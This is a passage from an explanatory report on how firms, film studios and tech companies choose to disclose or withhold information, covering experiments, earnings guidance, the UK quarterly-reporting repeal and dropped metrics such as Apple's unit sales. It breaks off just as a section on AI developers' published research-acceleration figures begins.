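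In Jin and colleagues' experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were less sceptical about withheld information than the theory predicts, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

The researchers also asked players what they believed. Senders who withheld more expected receivers to be more trusting, and senders' expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was a sensible response to the receivers they faced. Receivers mostly acted on their stated beliefs, so their mistakes came from those beliefs rather than from careless play.

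Feedback matters for a disclosure series because investors see the same firms year after year. In the example, a receiver who learned after each round that silence had hidden a 1 or a 2 would lower his guess to 1.5. Senders holding a 2 would then start to show it, and the receiver would lower his guess to 1. People who cannot reason their way through unraveling might still reach its result by experience. How quickly they do so outside a laboratory depends on whether they learn what the silence hid and connect that information to the silence.

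### Films that critics did not see

Hollywood studios usually show a film to critics well before its release. Occasionally they deliberately withhold it, a practice called cold opening, and the first reviews appear only after the opening weekend has begun. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* explains why cold opening is a good test of the theory. Showing a film to critics costs thousands of dollars, while the median film in the draft's sample cost $35 million to make. Studios also know roughly how good a film is because they almost always try it on test audiences. Moviegoers therefore have little reason to attribute a cold opening to the cost of screenings or to a studio's ignorance of its film's quality, so they should assume the worst, and studios should withhold only the very worst films.

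If moviegoers read silence correctly, a film withheld from critics before release should earn the same on average as an equally good film that critics had reviewed. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) covers 1,303 widely released films and finds that withholding, known as cold opening, was associated with 10–30% higher takings at American cinemas. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) gives more detail on the comparison, which allows for quality (the average score that critics eventually gave each film), budget, advertising, number of cinemas, stars, genre and season.

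The table converts their estimates into percentages.

| Release years | Films withheld from critics | Extra opening-weekend takings | Extra total US takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 43 of 778 | 6% (could be chance) | 13% (could be chance) |
| 2006–2009 | 93 of 525 | 35% | 47% |
| Whole period | 136 of 1,303 | 23% | 34% |

Studios chose which films to withhold, so these differences may partly reflect how the withheld films differed from the rest. The withheld films had an average critics' score of 30 out of 100, and none scored above 67, so the data cannot show what would happen if a studio withheld an excellent film. Brown and colleagues doubt that the studio would gain. To make the comparison fairer, they estimated how likely each film was to be withheld, based on its other characteristics, and compared films with similar probabilities. The estimated gain for the whole period rose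 to between a third and a half, but there was again no reliable gain before 2006.

This method cannot adjust for factors the researchers did not measure, such as a brilliant trailer for a terrible film. A studio with such a trailer would presumably spend heavily on showing it, so withheld films with unusually large marketing budgets should do especially well, but they did worse.

Two other observations are harder to explain by the studios' choices. People who saw the withheld films rated them about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films that critics had reviewed in advance. One would expect this if some of the audience had thought the films would be better. The gain was also smaller in foreign markets, especially Mexico, where films often opened after the American reviews had come out, so audiences could read about a film's quality and did not have to infer it.

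Brown and colleagues explain the results with a model in which people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, a moviegoer who takes no steps thinks studios withhold films at random, and expects a withheld film to score 50. One who takes one step realises that a studio facing such moviegoers would withhold every film below 50, and expects a withheld film to score 25. People who take more steps expect lower scores, but always above zero, because they know some moviegoers are naive.

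The early draft estimates that moviegoers take 1.12 steps on average. Under the 2013 paper's assumptions about how people vary, about a third of moviegoers would take no steps, and the average expectation for a withheld film would be about 31. A studio that understood this would withhold nearly a third of its films. In the draft's sample, which ends in mid-2006, studios withheld only 7%, as if they thought moviegoers took about eight steps.

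Studios seem to have discovered that they were showing critics too many films, since they withheld 6% of films in 2000–2005 and 18% in 2006–2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios noticed that withheld films often did well enough, while moviegoers learned more slowly, though they allow that the rise may have other explanations. Moviegoers got feedback by seeing the films, but a disappointed moviegoer may blame the director and never ask whether critics had seen the film first. Brown and colleagues also suspect that many people don't know whether a film had advance reviews. An audience may fail to discount silence because nobody has pointed it out.

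### Firms that give no guidance

Every naive cinemagoer who buys a ticket adds to a film's takings, and a sceptical one can only stay at home. In the stock market, an investor who realises that a silent firm is worth less than its price can sell the shares and push the price down, and a few such investors might be enough to correct everyone else's mistake.

Zhou and Zhou tested whether investors read silence correctly. Companies that gave no earnings guidance went on to report worse earnings than companies that gave it, so silence was a sign of bad news. If investors had fully understood this, share prices would already have fallen before the earnings came out and would not, on average, have fallen further. Zhou and Zhou therefore measured returns from two days before the next quarterly earnings announcement to five days after it, and subtracted the returns of companies of similar size.

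The shares of silent companies fell by an average of 0.41% over this period. Shares tend to rise slightly around earnings announcements, so the researchers also compared quarters with and without guidance. The difference was 0.59 percentage points. Both results held after the researchers adjusted for the usual measures of risk and for recent price trends.

These figures measure the part of the bad news that investors had missed, not how much they had already deducted from the price, so they can't be compared directly with the fall in price when companies announced they were ending guidance. They are also small for any one company. Zhou and Zhou compare them with well-known pricing errors, one of which is about 0.34% over eight trading days.

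The error may last partly because the average shortfall is only 0.41%. Shares as volatile as those in Chen and colleagues' study typically move by about 8.5% over eight days, so an investor can learn almost nothing from a single quarter and would need to follow roughly 1,700 silent quarters before the shortfall stood out clearly from chance.

Zhou and Zhou offer two reasons for the mispricing. First, investors have limited attention, so they may not notice that a forecast is missing or think through why. The researchers measured attention by the number of news articles about a company, the number of analysts following it and an index combining the two. Second, short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, can be difficult. Investors who don't own a silent company's shares have to do this to profit from a fall in their price.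 Where short selling is costly or impossible, sceptical investors cannot fully offset those who overlook the silence, so the shares can stay overpriced.

They also found that companies gave less guidance where attention and short selling were more limited. Their theory predicts this because a manager under less pressure from investors can withhold more bad news. But companies with few analysts may also give little guidance because nobody asks for it. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the opposite pattern among firms with a history of guidance, which gave more of it after losing an analyst.

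Incomplete scepticism can explain some silence even when every firm has a figure and publishing is free. Suppose values run evenly from 0 to 100, and a share λ of the price reflects investors who read nothing into silence and value a silent firm at 50. The other investors value it correctly, at half the threshold T. A firm at the threshold is indifferent, so

T = 50λ + (1 − λ)·T/2, which gives T = 100λ / (1 + λ).

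If λ is zero, the threshold is zero and every firm publishes. If λ is 0.2, the threshold is 17, and about one firm in six stays silent.

This partly solves Smith's puzzle of why firms that surely know something about their own earnings give no guidance. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Investor Learning Impacts Firm Behavior*, Frank Zhou says that managers issue no guidance about half the time. Naive investors alone could not account for that much silence, because in the formula half of firms stay silent only if λ is 1, meaning that no investor is sceptical. Disclosure must also have a cost, or managers must sometimes lack a forecast they are willing to stand behind.

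### What partial scepticism does to starting and stopping

The two-year example of the implicit commitment assumed that all investors read silence correctly. The table shows what changes if half of the price reflects investors who read nothing into silence and always value a silent firm at 50, whatever it published before. The numbers are again illustrative.

| | All investors sceptical | Half the price set by investors who read nothing into silence |
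|---|---|---|
| Single-date threshold | 41 | 46 |
| Price of year 2 silence after publishing in year 1 | 24 | 38 |
| Price of year 2 silence after silence in year 1 | 44 | 47 |
| Average year 2 loss from having published | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Year 1 threshold | 50 | 50 |

Firms now lose less by never starting a series or by quietly stopping one. A firm that publishes in year 1 and then falls silent gets 38 instead of 24, so publishing a first figure commits it less to continuing. The threshold for publishing that first figure hardly moves, though. Publishing in year 1 hurts the firm less in year 2, but staying silent in year 1 also hurts it less, and in this example the two effects almost cancel.

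Reluctance to start is weak evidence that managers fear the commitment. The commitment raises the threshold for starting by 9 points when all investors are fully sceptical, but by only about 4 when naive investors account for half the price. In the second case, more of the reluctance arises because investors do not punish silence much today.

What managers believe about investors may matter as much as what investors do. The senders in Jin and colleagues' experiment judged their audience accurately, but film studios for years treated moviegoers as far more suspicious than they were. If finance chiefs make the same mistake about investors, the fear of setting a precedent that Graham and colleagues recorded could keep firms from starting a series that they could stop with little harm.

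Partial scepticism also gives a company a reason to stop without saying so. Inattentive investors would learn from an announcement that the forecasts had ended, which may prompt them to ask why. In the example, a firm that stops quietly gets 38, but it would get 24 if an announcement made every investor sceptical. This may be one reason why so few of the firms that stopped in Houston and colleagues' study announced it, although some may have wanted to stay free to resume. Stopping quietly should help a company least when many analysts follow it, because they will notice the missing forecast anyway.

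Limited attention also bears on whether the law should require disclosure. Grossman's case against compulsory disclosure depends on sceptical buyers, and without them there is an economic argument for it under some conditions, according to the early draft of the film study. A company whose share price is too high because investors overlooked a missing forecast gains only a delay, since the price tends to come down when the company reports its earnings. A studio, however, keeps the ticket money, so moviegoers bear the loss. The studio's gain can even outlast the first reviews, since in the draft's data a strong opening weekend goes with higher takings afterwards, and withheld films did no better in later weeks than their opening weekends would predict.

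## Stops during a crisis or after a rule change

Two outside events each gave hundreds of companies a reason to stop publishing at the same time. In 2014 Britain dropped its rule that listed companies report every quarter, and in 2020 the pandemic made earnings hard to predict. These events make it easier to study stopping separately from a company's own troubles.

### Guidance withdrawn in 2020

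Between 16 March and 31 May 2020, 851 American companies announced that they were withdrawing guidance. Ole-Kristian Hope, Congcong Li, Mark Ma and Xijiang Su give this count in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post. For their own study, they searched company filings and news reports by hand and found 272 firms that withdrew guidance in March. They compared these with firms that had issued guidance before February and had not withdrawn it by the end of June.

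The study measured how badly the pandemic affected each firm by counting COVID-related words in its conference calls. Firms with more exposure were more likely to withdraw their forecasts, especially if they also faced a high risk of lawsuits, since a wrong forecast costs such firms more. Cyclical firms, labour-intensive firms and firms whose share prices had become more volatile were also more likely to withdraw. Expected future performance made no significant difference, although it had been a main reason for stopping in the early 2000s.

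Managers who wanted an excuse to stop might also have talked about the pandemic more, so the word count cannot fully separate real uncertainty from excuses. The volatility and industry results are harder to explain as excuses, because managers have little control over their firm's volatility or industry.

Trading in the firms' shares rose significantly when they announced the withdrawal, so investors noticed. But Hope and his co-authors found no significant fall in share prices, whichever measure of returns they used. A fall would have been hard to detect in March 2020, because prices were swinging violently and the announcements all came within a few weeks of each other. Analysts' forecasts spread further apart after a withdrawal, but their level did not change significantly, which suggests that analysts knew less about the firm without thinking worse of it.

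In calmer years, investors had reacted badly when firms withdrew forecasts. Marshall and Skinner (2017), in *Guiding in the Face of an Obligation to Update*, studied firms whose annual forecast turned out to be far off, which happens to about a third of firms that issue one. Lawyers advise such firms to correct the forecast, because investors may still be relying on it. Nearly all of them tell investors something, but about 5% cancel the forecast without giving a new one. Over three days, the shares of firms that cancelled returned 4% less than those of firms that issued a new forecast, after adjusting for characteristics that make withdrawal more likely.

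This figure is a gap between two groups of firms rather than a fall in price, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2020 result. It does show that investors could treat a withdrawal as bad news even when guidance was not ending, since 95% of the firms that withdrew later guided again. In the pandemic study, too, no firm said in its withdrawal announcement that it was giving up guidance. Investors most likely responded more mildly in 2020 because they could see why a forecast had become impossible.

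### Firms that did not resume

Firms that withdrew their guidance during the pandemic could resume it or stay silent once the uncertainty had passed. In the working paper *Do Firms Get "Stuck" Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?*, Call, Melessa and Volant (2024) used this choice to look for firms that had wanted to stop before the pandemic but feared the effect on their share price.

Call and colleagues began with 312 firms that had given quarterly guidance in at least five of the eight quarters of 2018 and 2019, and again around the turn of 2020. Through the spring and summer of 2020, 132 of them kept giving guidance and 180 suspended it. By the end of 2021, 110 of the 180 had resumed, including Bath & Body Works in early 2021. The other 70, including Abbott Laboratories, had not, and the study counts these as having stopped. Call and colleagues report that firms stopped at more than three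 times the usual rate for 2010–2019.

Call and colleagues generally define a stop as at least five silent quarters in a row, one more than earlier studies required. The 70 firms had been silent for about seven quarters. This may still be too short to call the stops permanent, because the firms that resumed in Houston and colleagues' study typically took six quarters to do so. They checked their results using earlier cut-off dates but not later ones, so some of the 70 may have resumed in 2022.

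They predicted that the firms that did not resume would have had less to gain from guidance before the pandemic, or more to lose, and looked for three traits:

- They would have met or beaten analysts' forecasts less often. A firm can use guidance to steer analysts toward a figure it can reach, and one that fails at this gets less out of guiding.
- They would have missed their own guidance more often, which embarrasses managers and costs them credibility.
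- Their investors would have paid more attention to quarterly earnings, as measured by the extra trading around each announcement.

The data support the first and third predictions, but the two groups did not differ reliably on the second. Analysts had also changed their forecasts less in response to guidance from the firms that later stopped. The pandemic does not seem to explain who resumed, because both groups had been about equally exposed to it. Firms with a higher risk of lawsuits were more likely to resume.

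The first trait is weaker evidence of reluctance than it looks. The firms that stopped in Houston and colleagues' study had it too, and they had poor results to hide. In Call and colleagues' data, less profitable firms were also less likely to resume. A firm that expected bad news could resemble the firms in both studies.

Later share prices separate the two explanations better. If the 70 firms had stopped to hide bad news, their shares should have done badly once the news came out. The table gives the average abnormal return (here, the share's return minus the market's) for firms that stopped during the pandemic and firms that stopped in 2010–2019, starting from the month of the first earnings announcement without guidance.

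| Months after the stop | Stopped in the pandemic | Stopped in 2010–2019 | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5% | −1.2% | Yes |
| 2 | +7.0% | −1.2% | Unlikely |
| 4 | +13.0% | −1.3% | Unlikely |
| 6 | +15.9% | −2.2% | Unlikely |

Call and colleagues conclude that strong firms had been giving guidance reluctantly, because they feared the penalty for stopping, and took the chance to quit. They call such guidance "involuntary" voluntary disclosure. They argue that even a temporary fall in the share price, which a strong firm's results would soon correct, can hurt managers because it may attract a takeover bid or a lawsuit, or reduce their pay. Einhorn and Ziv's model relies on a similar assumption, that managers care about the share price at each date and not just in the end.

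The returns may have another explanation. They are measured against the whole market, weighted toward the largest companies, during a recovery from a crash. If smaller or harder-hit firms rebounded faster, the pandemic stoppers would look strong whatever they did about guidance. Comparing them with the 110 firms that resumed guidance would address this, since those firms went through the same recovery, but the paper compares the stoppers only with firms that stopped in earlier years.

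The first row of the table also provides little evidence about the penalty. In 2010–2019, the average return in the month of the stop was only −1.2%. Monthly returns vary so much that this average does not rule out a real penalty of several points, but the study adds no new evidence of one and relies on the earlier event studies.

Even if Call and colleagues are right, most firms did not keep guiding out of fear of a penalty. Of the 180 that suspended guidance, 61% resumed it when they could have stayed away. Some of the 70 that did not resume would have stopped anyway, about 20 if the normal rate of stopping was just under a third of the pandemic rate. That leaves around 50 firms, a little over a quarter of those that suspended, that may have been waiting for an excuse. The 132 firms that never suspended may include others that wanted to stop, but the pandemic affected them too little for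 them to blame it.

### Britain's quarterly statements

Unlike the pandemic, the British rule change affected what companies had to publish, not what they knew. British listed companies already published annual and half-yearly accounts. Following a European directive, the regulator also required a statement in each of the other two quarters, for financial years starting after 20 January 2007. The statement did not have to include accounts, only an explanation of important events and a general description of the company's position.

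Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, count 224 companies that already reported quarterly by choice and 515 that began because of the rule. In 2012, a review by the economist John Kay, requested by the government, recommended that Britain abolish the requirement in order to discourage short-term thinking. The European Union changed its directive in 2013, and the British regulator dropped the rule in November 2014.

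Of the 471 companies in the sample, only 45, just under 10%, had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019), a fuller version of the study, gives the same number for October 2016. The companies that stopped were relatively small and had not given guidance on future earnings or sales while the rule was in force. Energy companies were the largest group, followed by utilities. Both industries invest over long periods, which is a defensible reason to dislike quarterly reporting, but many energy companies also made heavy losses in 2015 and may not have wanted to report them more often than required.

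The repeal came close to testing whether past disclosure causes later disclosure, because the rule had forced many companies to publish updates between half-yearly reports and they were now free to stop. Of the 471 companies, at most 224 had reported quarterly by choice before 2007, so at least 247 had not. Of the 45 companies that stopped, 36 were in this second group, so at most about 15% of the group stopped. Many companies that had published no updates between half-yearly reports before the rule therefore kept publishing them after its repeal in 2014.

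An implicit commitment would explain this, since the companies had spent seven years showing investors that they could produce the statement. Pozen and colleagues mention fear of a bad signal as one possible reason for continuing, particularly for companies whose prospects were good. They also give several less dramatic reasons:

- The companies had already set up the process, and a short statement in words cost little to repeat.
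- A company that stopped would still have had to disclose price-sensitive news promptly. Executives preferred a regular date to a series of reactions to events.
- Some companies had competitors or a second share listing in the United States, where quarterly reporting was compulsory.

Pressure from large shareholders is a less convincing reason, because the main association of British fund managers called for an end to quarterly reporting in 2016.

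Some companies that kept publishing quarterly reports also removed figures from them. In 2005, 52% of the early volunteers gave both sales and earnings in their quarterly reports. By 2010, only 19% did. If the percentages apply to all 224, roughly 70 companies had stopped giving both figures, including any that still gave sales but not earnings. That is more than the 45 that later stopped reporting altogether. Nallareddy and colleagues suggest that companies took the regulator's acceptance of purely verbal reports as a sign that they could drop the numbers. However, the decline had begun before 2007, and the financial crisis came in the middle of it.

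Pozen and colleagues measured how analysts responded to the stops, but not how share prices did. Companies that stopped lost significantly more analysts than those that continued, which also lost some. The remaining analysts' forecasts did not become significantly less accurate, perhaps because they found the information elsewhere. The companies that stopped were small and gave no guidance, so they may have been the most likely to lose analysts anyway. Their investment did not change significantly, so their results do not support the main argument for dropping the rule.

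### The American proposal

The United States may soon provide a larger test. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to let companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. President Trump had raised the idea in his first term, and the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has championed it. As in Britain, each company would decide whether to stop quarterly reporting.

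In July the CFA Institute, the Investment Adviser Association and the CFP Board, which represent or certify investment professionals, warned that half-yearly filing would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). The rule was still a proposal on 23 November, the date of *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), an overview by the law firm A&O Shearman. The overview says that the SEC expects to finish some of its rules for public companies in early 2027 but gives no date for this one. The firm also doubts that the whole programme will outlast the current administration.

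British experience suggests that most companies would carry on reporting quarterly, but an American company would save more by stopping, because its quarterly filing contains full financial statements and much else, while a British one could be a few pages of text. An American company might also be less willing to stop if it expected the next administration to make it start again.

### What a shared excuse does to silence

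Far more companies used the pandemic as a reason to stop than used the British repeal, and the formula for the price of silence helps explain the difference. In another example with illustrative numbers, a company has published before, so investors think there is only a 0.1 chance that it has no figure. A crisis then leaves some companies unable to forecast, whatever their prospects.

| Share of companies the crisis leaves unable to forecast | Price of silence | Silent companies, out of 100 | Share of silent companies that are hiding a figure |
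|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 32 | 68% |
| A quarter | 36 | 57 | 43% |
| Half | 43 | 74 | 26% |
| Three quarters | 47 | 88 | 12% |

When the crisis affects half of companies, investors value a company that goes silent at 43, almost the same as the 44 they would pay in the two-year example for a silent company that had never published. While the crisis lasts, the implicit commitment therefore barely lowers the company's price. Companies with bad news also benefit, since one with a figure of 10 can get 43 by staying silent, instead of the 24 it used to get.

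A company that stopped reporting after the British repeal would be in the first row of the table. The repeal allowed companies to stop reporting but did not make any of them less able to report, so investors had no new innocent explanation for a missing statement. The companies that kept reporting made investors more suspicious of any that stopped, as in Dye and Sridhar's model. Permission to stop protects a company only if many strong companies stop too.

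The table also suggests that the protection should end with the crisis. A company's silence during a crisis gives investors very little evidence of whether it has lost its ability to forecast, so they keep believing that it can. If ability persists from year to year, as in the earlier example, investors would price the company's silence at 31 in the first normal year, down from 43. A company that had stopped in ordinary times would by then be in its second silent year and priced at 37. On this reasoning, companies that used the pandemic to stop for good only postponed the penalty.

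The returns that Call and colleagues report show no sign of a delayed penalty over the first six months, but three things could have hidden or prevented one. A company that does not resume has nothing to announce, so inattentive investors may never notice. Dozens of companies stayed silent together, which made each look less suspicious. And if their results were good, investors would have concluded that the silence had not concealed bad news. Share prices in the weeks when the other 110 companies resumed would help to distinguish these explanations, because the 70 that did not resume then lost their excuse for silence.

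## Companies that dropped a metric of their own

Many companies publish figures that accounting rules do not define, such as the number of phones sold or website visitors. A company can stop publishing one of these figures more quietly than it can stop giving earnings guidance.

When a streaming service stops publishing its subscriber count, investors may never learn what the silence concealed, because the company's accounts do not show the number and usually nobody else reports it. By contrast, if a firm gives no forecast, its accounts still show a few weeks later what it earned. Jin and colleagues found that people underestimated what silence concealed when they got no feedback about what had been withheld.

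A company chooses how to calculate its metric, and can change the method or offer a different metric instead. Houston and colleagues looked for gaps in a database to find companies that had stopped giving guidance. That approach would miss a company that replaced one user count with another, because the replacement leaves no gap.

A retailer can change how it calculates same-store sales growth and still report the figure every quarter under the same name. The metric covers only stores that have been open for some minimum time, often a year. Suppose stores open for more than 18 months account for 90% of sales and are growing by 1%. Stores open for 12 to 18 months account for the other 10%, and their sales are falling by 10% as the novelty wears off. With a one-year minimum, the retailer reports a 0.1% decline, but raising the minimum to 18 months turns that into 1% growth.

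Investors pay attention to such metrics. Givoly, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Key performance indicators as supplements to earnings*, studied 28 metrics in the airline, oil and gas, pharmaceutical and retail industries. In three of the four industries, share prices responded to surprises in the most widely followed metrics, beyond their response to earnings and revenue. But same-store sales were less informative to investors when a retailer changed its method or did not explain it, so redefining a metric has some downside.

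### Apple's unit sales

On 1 November 2018, Apple's finance chief, Luca Maestri, told analysts that from the next quarter the company would no longer publish how many iPhones, iPads and Macs it sold. He said that unit sales in any 90 days did not necessarily represent the strength of the business (Kelleher, 2018, *Apple Will Stop Disclosing How Many iPhones, iPads, and Macs It Sells*). iClarified also quotes the arguments that Apple now sold its products at a wider range of prices, which made unit counts less meaningful, and that its main competitors did not publish quarterly unit sales either.

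Over the previous year, iPhone unit sales had risen only 0.4%, while iPhone revenue had risen 18% to almost $167 billion, according to Fortune (2018). Nearly all the revenue growth therefore came from higher prices and more expensive models. Maestri was right that unit sales no longer tracked revenue, but investors could use them to see how much Apple's growth depended on charging more for each phone.

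Apple replaced its unit sales figures with revenue and cost of sales for all products together and all services together, AlphaStreet reported. Investors could now calculate a profit margin for each. Apple also said it would make qualitative comments on unit sales when it thought they would be useful.

Apple's shares fell as much as 7.3% in after-hours trading, from $222.22 to $206, according to Cult of Mac. On the same call, Apple warned that exchange rates would cost it $2 billion in the holiday quarter. It was also unsure whether it could make enough of some products, and VentureBeat (2018) reported worries about emerging markets.

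### Netflix's subscriber count

Netflix announced on 18 April 2024 that it would stop publishing its quarterly subscriber count and average revenue per subscriber, starting with the first quarter of 2025. In a letter to shareholders, quoted in CBS News' *Netflix to stop reporting quarterly subscriber numbers in 2025*, the company explained that subscriber growth had been a good guide to its future when it had little revenue or profit, but that it now made a substantial profit and had new sources of income such as advertising.

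The subscriber figures Netflix planned to drop were strong. It had added 9.33 million subscribers in the quarter, more than analysts expected, and had 269.6 million in total. Revenue was up 14.8% on the year before and operating income 54%, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix adds 9.3M global subs in Q1*. Netflix was therefore not hiding a poor current figure, though it may have expected growth to slow. It had lost 200,000 subscribers in the same quarter two years earlier.

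Netflix's shares fell by more than 4.5% in after-hours trading (Gruber, 2024). *Decomposing Firms' Revenue into Price and Quantity* (2024), a working paper on sales disclosure, puts the fall at 7.3%. Netflix had also forecast that its earnings would drop from $5.28 a share to $4.68 in the next quarter and that revenue would hardly grow, according to *Netflix to stop publishing quarterly subscriber numbers* (Bowman, 2024).

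Netflix said its main financial measures were revenue and operating margin, and that the time people spent watching was the best indicator of their satisfaction (TheWrap's *Netflix to Stop Reporting Subscriber Numbers in 2025* quotes the letter). It promised to keep publishing revenue by region and to announce major subscriber milestones, which are almost always good news. If Netflix announced that it had passed 300 million subscribers and then published no subscriber figures for two years, investors could not tell whether the number was growing slowly or falling.

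Netflix's policy is weaker than the commitment not to disclose that Chen and colleagues described in 2011, because the company kept the option of publishing good news. A long wait for a milestone may therefore still look like bad news.

### Twitter's change of metric

On 7 February 2019, Twitter said it would stop publishing its monthly user count after the first quarter and report "monetizable daily active users" instead. According to TheWrap's *Twitter Finally Reports Daily User Base, Posts Strong Q4 Revenue Growth*, these are people who use Twitter on a given day through its website or an app that can show advertisements. AdExchanger reported that Ned Segal, the finance chief, said Twitter wanted one metric that reflected its goals of giving people something valuable every day and earning money from their use.

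Twitter's monthly users had fallen for three straight quarters, as eMarketer's *Four Takeaways from Twitter’s Q4 Earnings* points out. They were at 321 million, down from 330 million a year earlier. The new daily measure had risen 9% to 126 million. Twitter attributed the fall partly to sending fewer email notifications and removing trolls and bots. AdExchanger remarked that the change of metric drew attention away from the fall.

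Twitter's explanation and AdExchanger's remark could both be right. Daily users had grown by 11 million in a year, rising from about 35% of monthly users to 39%. Fewer people used Twitter in a month, but those who did seem to have used it more often. A daily measure suits a company that sells advertising, but nobody outside Twitter knows whether it would have switched if daily users had been falling too.

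Twitter's shares fell more than 7% before the market opened. Reuters' *Twitter shares sink after weaker-than-expected revenue forecast* (2019) attributed the drop to the revenue forecast and rising costs, not to the change of metric. Twitter expected operating income of $5 million to $35 million in the next quarter, compared with $74.9 million a year earlier, and planned to increase operating expenses by 20%, according to Fortune (2019).

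To see how investors might interpret such a switch, suppose a company's worth is the average of two scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The company publishes only one score a year. Last year it published the first, but that score has now dropped to 20, so it publishes the second, which is 70.

- Investors who read nothing into the switch assume that the missing score is average, at 50, and value the company at 60. If it had kept to the first score, they would have valued it at 35.
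- Investors who realise that the company publishes whichever score is higher assume that the missing one is somewhere below 70, or 35 on average, and value the company at 52.5.

The company is worth 45. On average, the sceptical investors correctly value companies that publish a 70, but they overpay for this one because its unpublished score is unusually low.

### Three falls of about 7%

Apple, Netflix and Twitter shares all fell by about 7%, but these falls cannot measure the penalty for dropping a metric. Each company published several pieces of news within a few hours, and the change in its share price reflects all of them together. An event study of a single company cannot average out the other news.

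The prices also come mostly from trading outside normal hours, and nobody adjusted them for market-wide movements. Journalists and researchers are more likely to remember a company that dropped a metric if its shares then fell. *Decomposing Firms' Revenue into Price and Quantity*, which cites Apple and Netflix, calls such evidence anecdotal.

### Evidence from larger groups

Many American retailers that used to report same-store sales every month now report them only each quarter. Wal-Mart said it stopped because quarterly reporting suited its long-term view, avoided swings caused by the calendar and matched the practice of most other large retailers, according to RetailWire. One consultant called the change the loss of a very important indicator of consumer spending. Target's 2012 announcement, quoted in *Target to Join Crowd Not Reporting Monthly Sales* (Ausick, 2012), also mentioned the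 practice of "the vast majority" of its peers. McDonald's gave a similar reason when it stopped during a turnaround, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *McDonald's gets more secretive in turnaround*.

Each retailer that stops reporting monthly sales makes the next one's silence look less suspicious, which is Dye and Sridhar's theory in reverse. Macy's resumed monthly reports in 2008 to give investors as much information as possible, but later stopped again because most other retailers had, according to RetailWire's *Will Monthly Sales Reporting Be Missed?*.

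*The value relevance of timely information* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that share returns and analysts' forecasts moved with both monthly and quarterly same-store sales. The quarterly figure mattered less to investors when a retailer also published monthly ones, probably because investors already knew much of what the quarterly figure would show. A retailer that ends its monthly reports therefore mostly delays the news until the end of the quarter, whereas Apple no longer publishes its unit sales at all.

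India provides evidence of what investors lose when companies stop publishing sales quantities. Until 2011, Indian manufacturers had to publish the quantity of each product they sold as well as the revenue from it. The government then dropped the requirement so that its format for accounts would be closer to international standards. *Decomposing Firms' Revenue into Price and Quantity* uses the old data to compare growth from selling more with growth from charging more. For a typical 9.6% rise in a product's revenue, growth slowed by about 2.1 percentage points the next year if the rise came entirely from price, but by only 0.3 points if it came entirely from quantity.

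Service companies, which had never had to publish quantities, served as a comparison group for manufacturers. After the requirement ended, analysts' errors in forecasting manufacturers' revenue increased by about 2.86 times. Manufacturers' share prices also moved an extra 0.42 percentage points over three days when they reported earnings, presumably because investors had known less beforehand. Service companies' share price reactions to earnings did not change significantly.

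When Apple stopped publishing iPhone unit sales, its iPhone revenue had been growing almost entirely through higher prices. If Apple's products behaved like those of Indian manufacturers, investors had reason to expect slower growth, and they would have seen the warning in unit sales. But the Indian companies stopped because a legal requirement ended, not by choice, so the study measures the value of the information and not how investors respond to a company that decides to withhold it.

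### What the SEC expects when a metric changes

In January 2020, the SEC issued guidance on metrics such as same-store sales, subscriber numbers, and daily and monthly active users (Federal Register, 2020). The guidance covers the part of a company's regular reports where managers discuss its results. The SEC generally expects a company that publishes such a metric to define it and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it.

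A company that changes how it calculates or presents a metric should consider disclosing four things, as far as they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. Twitter changed its metric a year before the guidance, but its figures show what a company in the same position might now have to disclose.

| What the company should consider disclosing | Applied to a change like Twitter's |
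|---|---|
| How the new method differs from the old | The new figure counts daily use and leaves out people whom the company cannot show advertisements |
| The reasons for the change | The company wants one measure that reflects daily use and advertising income |
| The effect on the figures it now reports and those it reported before | The new figure is 126 million and grew by 9% in a year; the old one is 321 million and fell by 2.7% |
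| Any other difference that matters for understanding its performance or prospects | Fewer people use the service at least once a month |

If the change is significant, the company should also consider recalculating its past figures by the new method. The retailer that raised its minimum from 12 to 18 months would then restate earlier quarters using the 18-month minimum, so investors could see whether growth had improved. The SEC reminds companies to have controls that keep their metrics accurate and consistent.

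The guidance does not cover what a company should do when it drops a metric. The nearest requirement, which is older, is that a company must disclose the key variables its managers use to run the business if these are material to investors. A company that still manages itself by its subscriber count would therefore find it harder to justify withholding the number. This gives companies a legal reason, besides any sincere one, to say that a dropped metric no longer matters much, and Apple and Netflix both said something close to that.

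Companies first judge for themselves what is material, but SEC staff can question their judgement. JD Supra reproduces an exchange in which the staff noticed that News Corp, a media company, discussed measures such as subscriber numbers and cancellation rates on its earnings calls. They asked it to include these in its filings with comparable figures for earlier periods, or explain why this was unnecessary, and the company agreed to add several of them. By 2023, metrics had become a common subject of staff comments and had led to occasional enforcement cases, according to *Disclosure Transparency* (2023). But the staff noticed News Corp's metrics because its executives still talked about them, and they have much less to ask about when a company stops mentioning a metric everywhere.

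## What AI developers have published about AI in their own research

A research-acceleration figure is a number an AI developer publishes for how much of its own AI research AI does, or how much AI speeds that research up. Publishing one is voluntary, like publishing a subscriber count. If AI developers shared the finance chiefs' fear of setting a precedent, they would seldom publish a first figure.

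At least three developers published such figures in 2026: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and a programming tool called Codex; and Google, which makes the Gemini models. Their researchers increasingly hand work to agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing a program, without a person directing each step. The table lists the main figures.

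| Published in 2026 | Developer | Figure | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
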